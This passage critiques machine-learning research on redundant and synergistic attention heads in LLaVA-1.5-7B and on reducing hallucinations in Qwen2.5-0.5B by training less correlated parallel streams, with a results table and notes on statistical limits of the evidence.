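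Their study does not show how common causal redundancy is. They count a head as causally redundant if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the average for its layer. They report that the effects are roughly normally distributed, so about 0.13% of heads would fall below this threshold. That is one or two of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of their main models. Excluding so few heads should make little difference. On a test of whether the model reports absent objects, it scored 87.84 with the usual threshold and 87.89 with one that excluded no heads. However, another of their comparisons gives 86.89 without the exclusion step.

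Changing one head at a time also misses groups of heads that can replace one another, as with the "an" neurons. The test measures effects only at the layer's output, so it misses any compensation or amplification in later layers.

The "synergy heads" in the study's title are those that rely fairly evenly on the picture and the text. Qin and colleagues also calculate a synergy score by subtracting the separate effects of the picture and the text from their joint effect. They explain that this approximates synergy minus redundancy, so a negative score means that redundancy exceeds synergy, though synergy may still be present.

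### Correlated errors in parallel streams

Redundant units can protect a network against damage, but they do not help it average out errors if they all make the same ones. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, apply this idea to hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. They run several slightly different versions of the same model, called streams, on each input and combine their final activations. They treat each stream's activations as a correct signal plus noise, so the variance of the average follows the pooling formula for neurons. If this variance is V, a standard inequality limits the probability of an error larger than δ to V/(V + δ²). If each stream has a noise variance of 1 and δ = 2, the limit is 20% for a single stream. For four streams, it falls to about 6% if their noise is independent but stays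 at 20% if their noise is identical.

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They gave each stream its own small set of trainable weights and penalised correlations between streams during training. They measured similarity with an index that is 0 if the streams are unrelated and 1 if they are the same up to scale, based on the angle between the streams' activations at one layer. The table shows results for four streams, including the average change across six hallucination tests relative to a single stream.

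| Type of streams | Similarity index | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 0.999 | +0.5% |
| Separate weights | 0.354 | +2.9% |
| Separate weights and penalty, all layer parts | 0.153 | +4.9% |
| Separate weights and penalty, attention only | 0.411 | +12.8% |

Making the streams less alike clearly helped. But the most diverse streams did not do best, although the theory predicts that the limit on errors falls as the index falls. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar conclude that where in the model the streams differ matters more than how much they differ overall.

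The similarity index also differs from the noise correlation in the pooling formula because it is a total measure, which compares the streams' whole activations, including the signal. If every stream produced exactly the correct activations, the index would be 1 even though there were no errors to correlate. The paper proves that a low index limits the noise correlation, but only under several assumptions, including that the noise is a linear function of the whole activations.

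To test for a causal effect, they copied activations from one stream into another at random positions. This raised the index by about 0.03 and lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The very small p-values they report are hard to reconcile with standard errors of about one percentage point. Copying activations also disrupts the model in other ways.

A more direct test would measure the noise correlation between streams across many rewordings of each question. It would still miss mistakes the streams make on every wording, because those mistakes are part of each question's average. To detect them, the researcher could count how often different streams give the same wrong answer.
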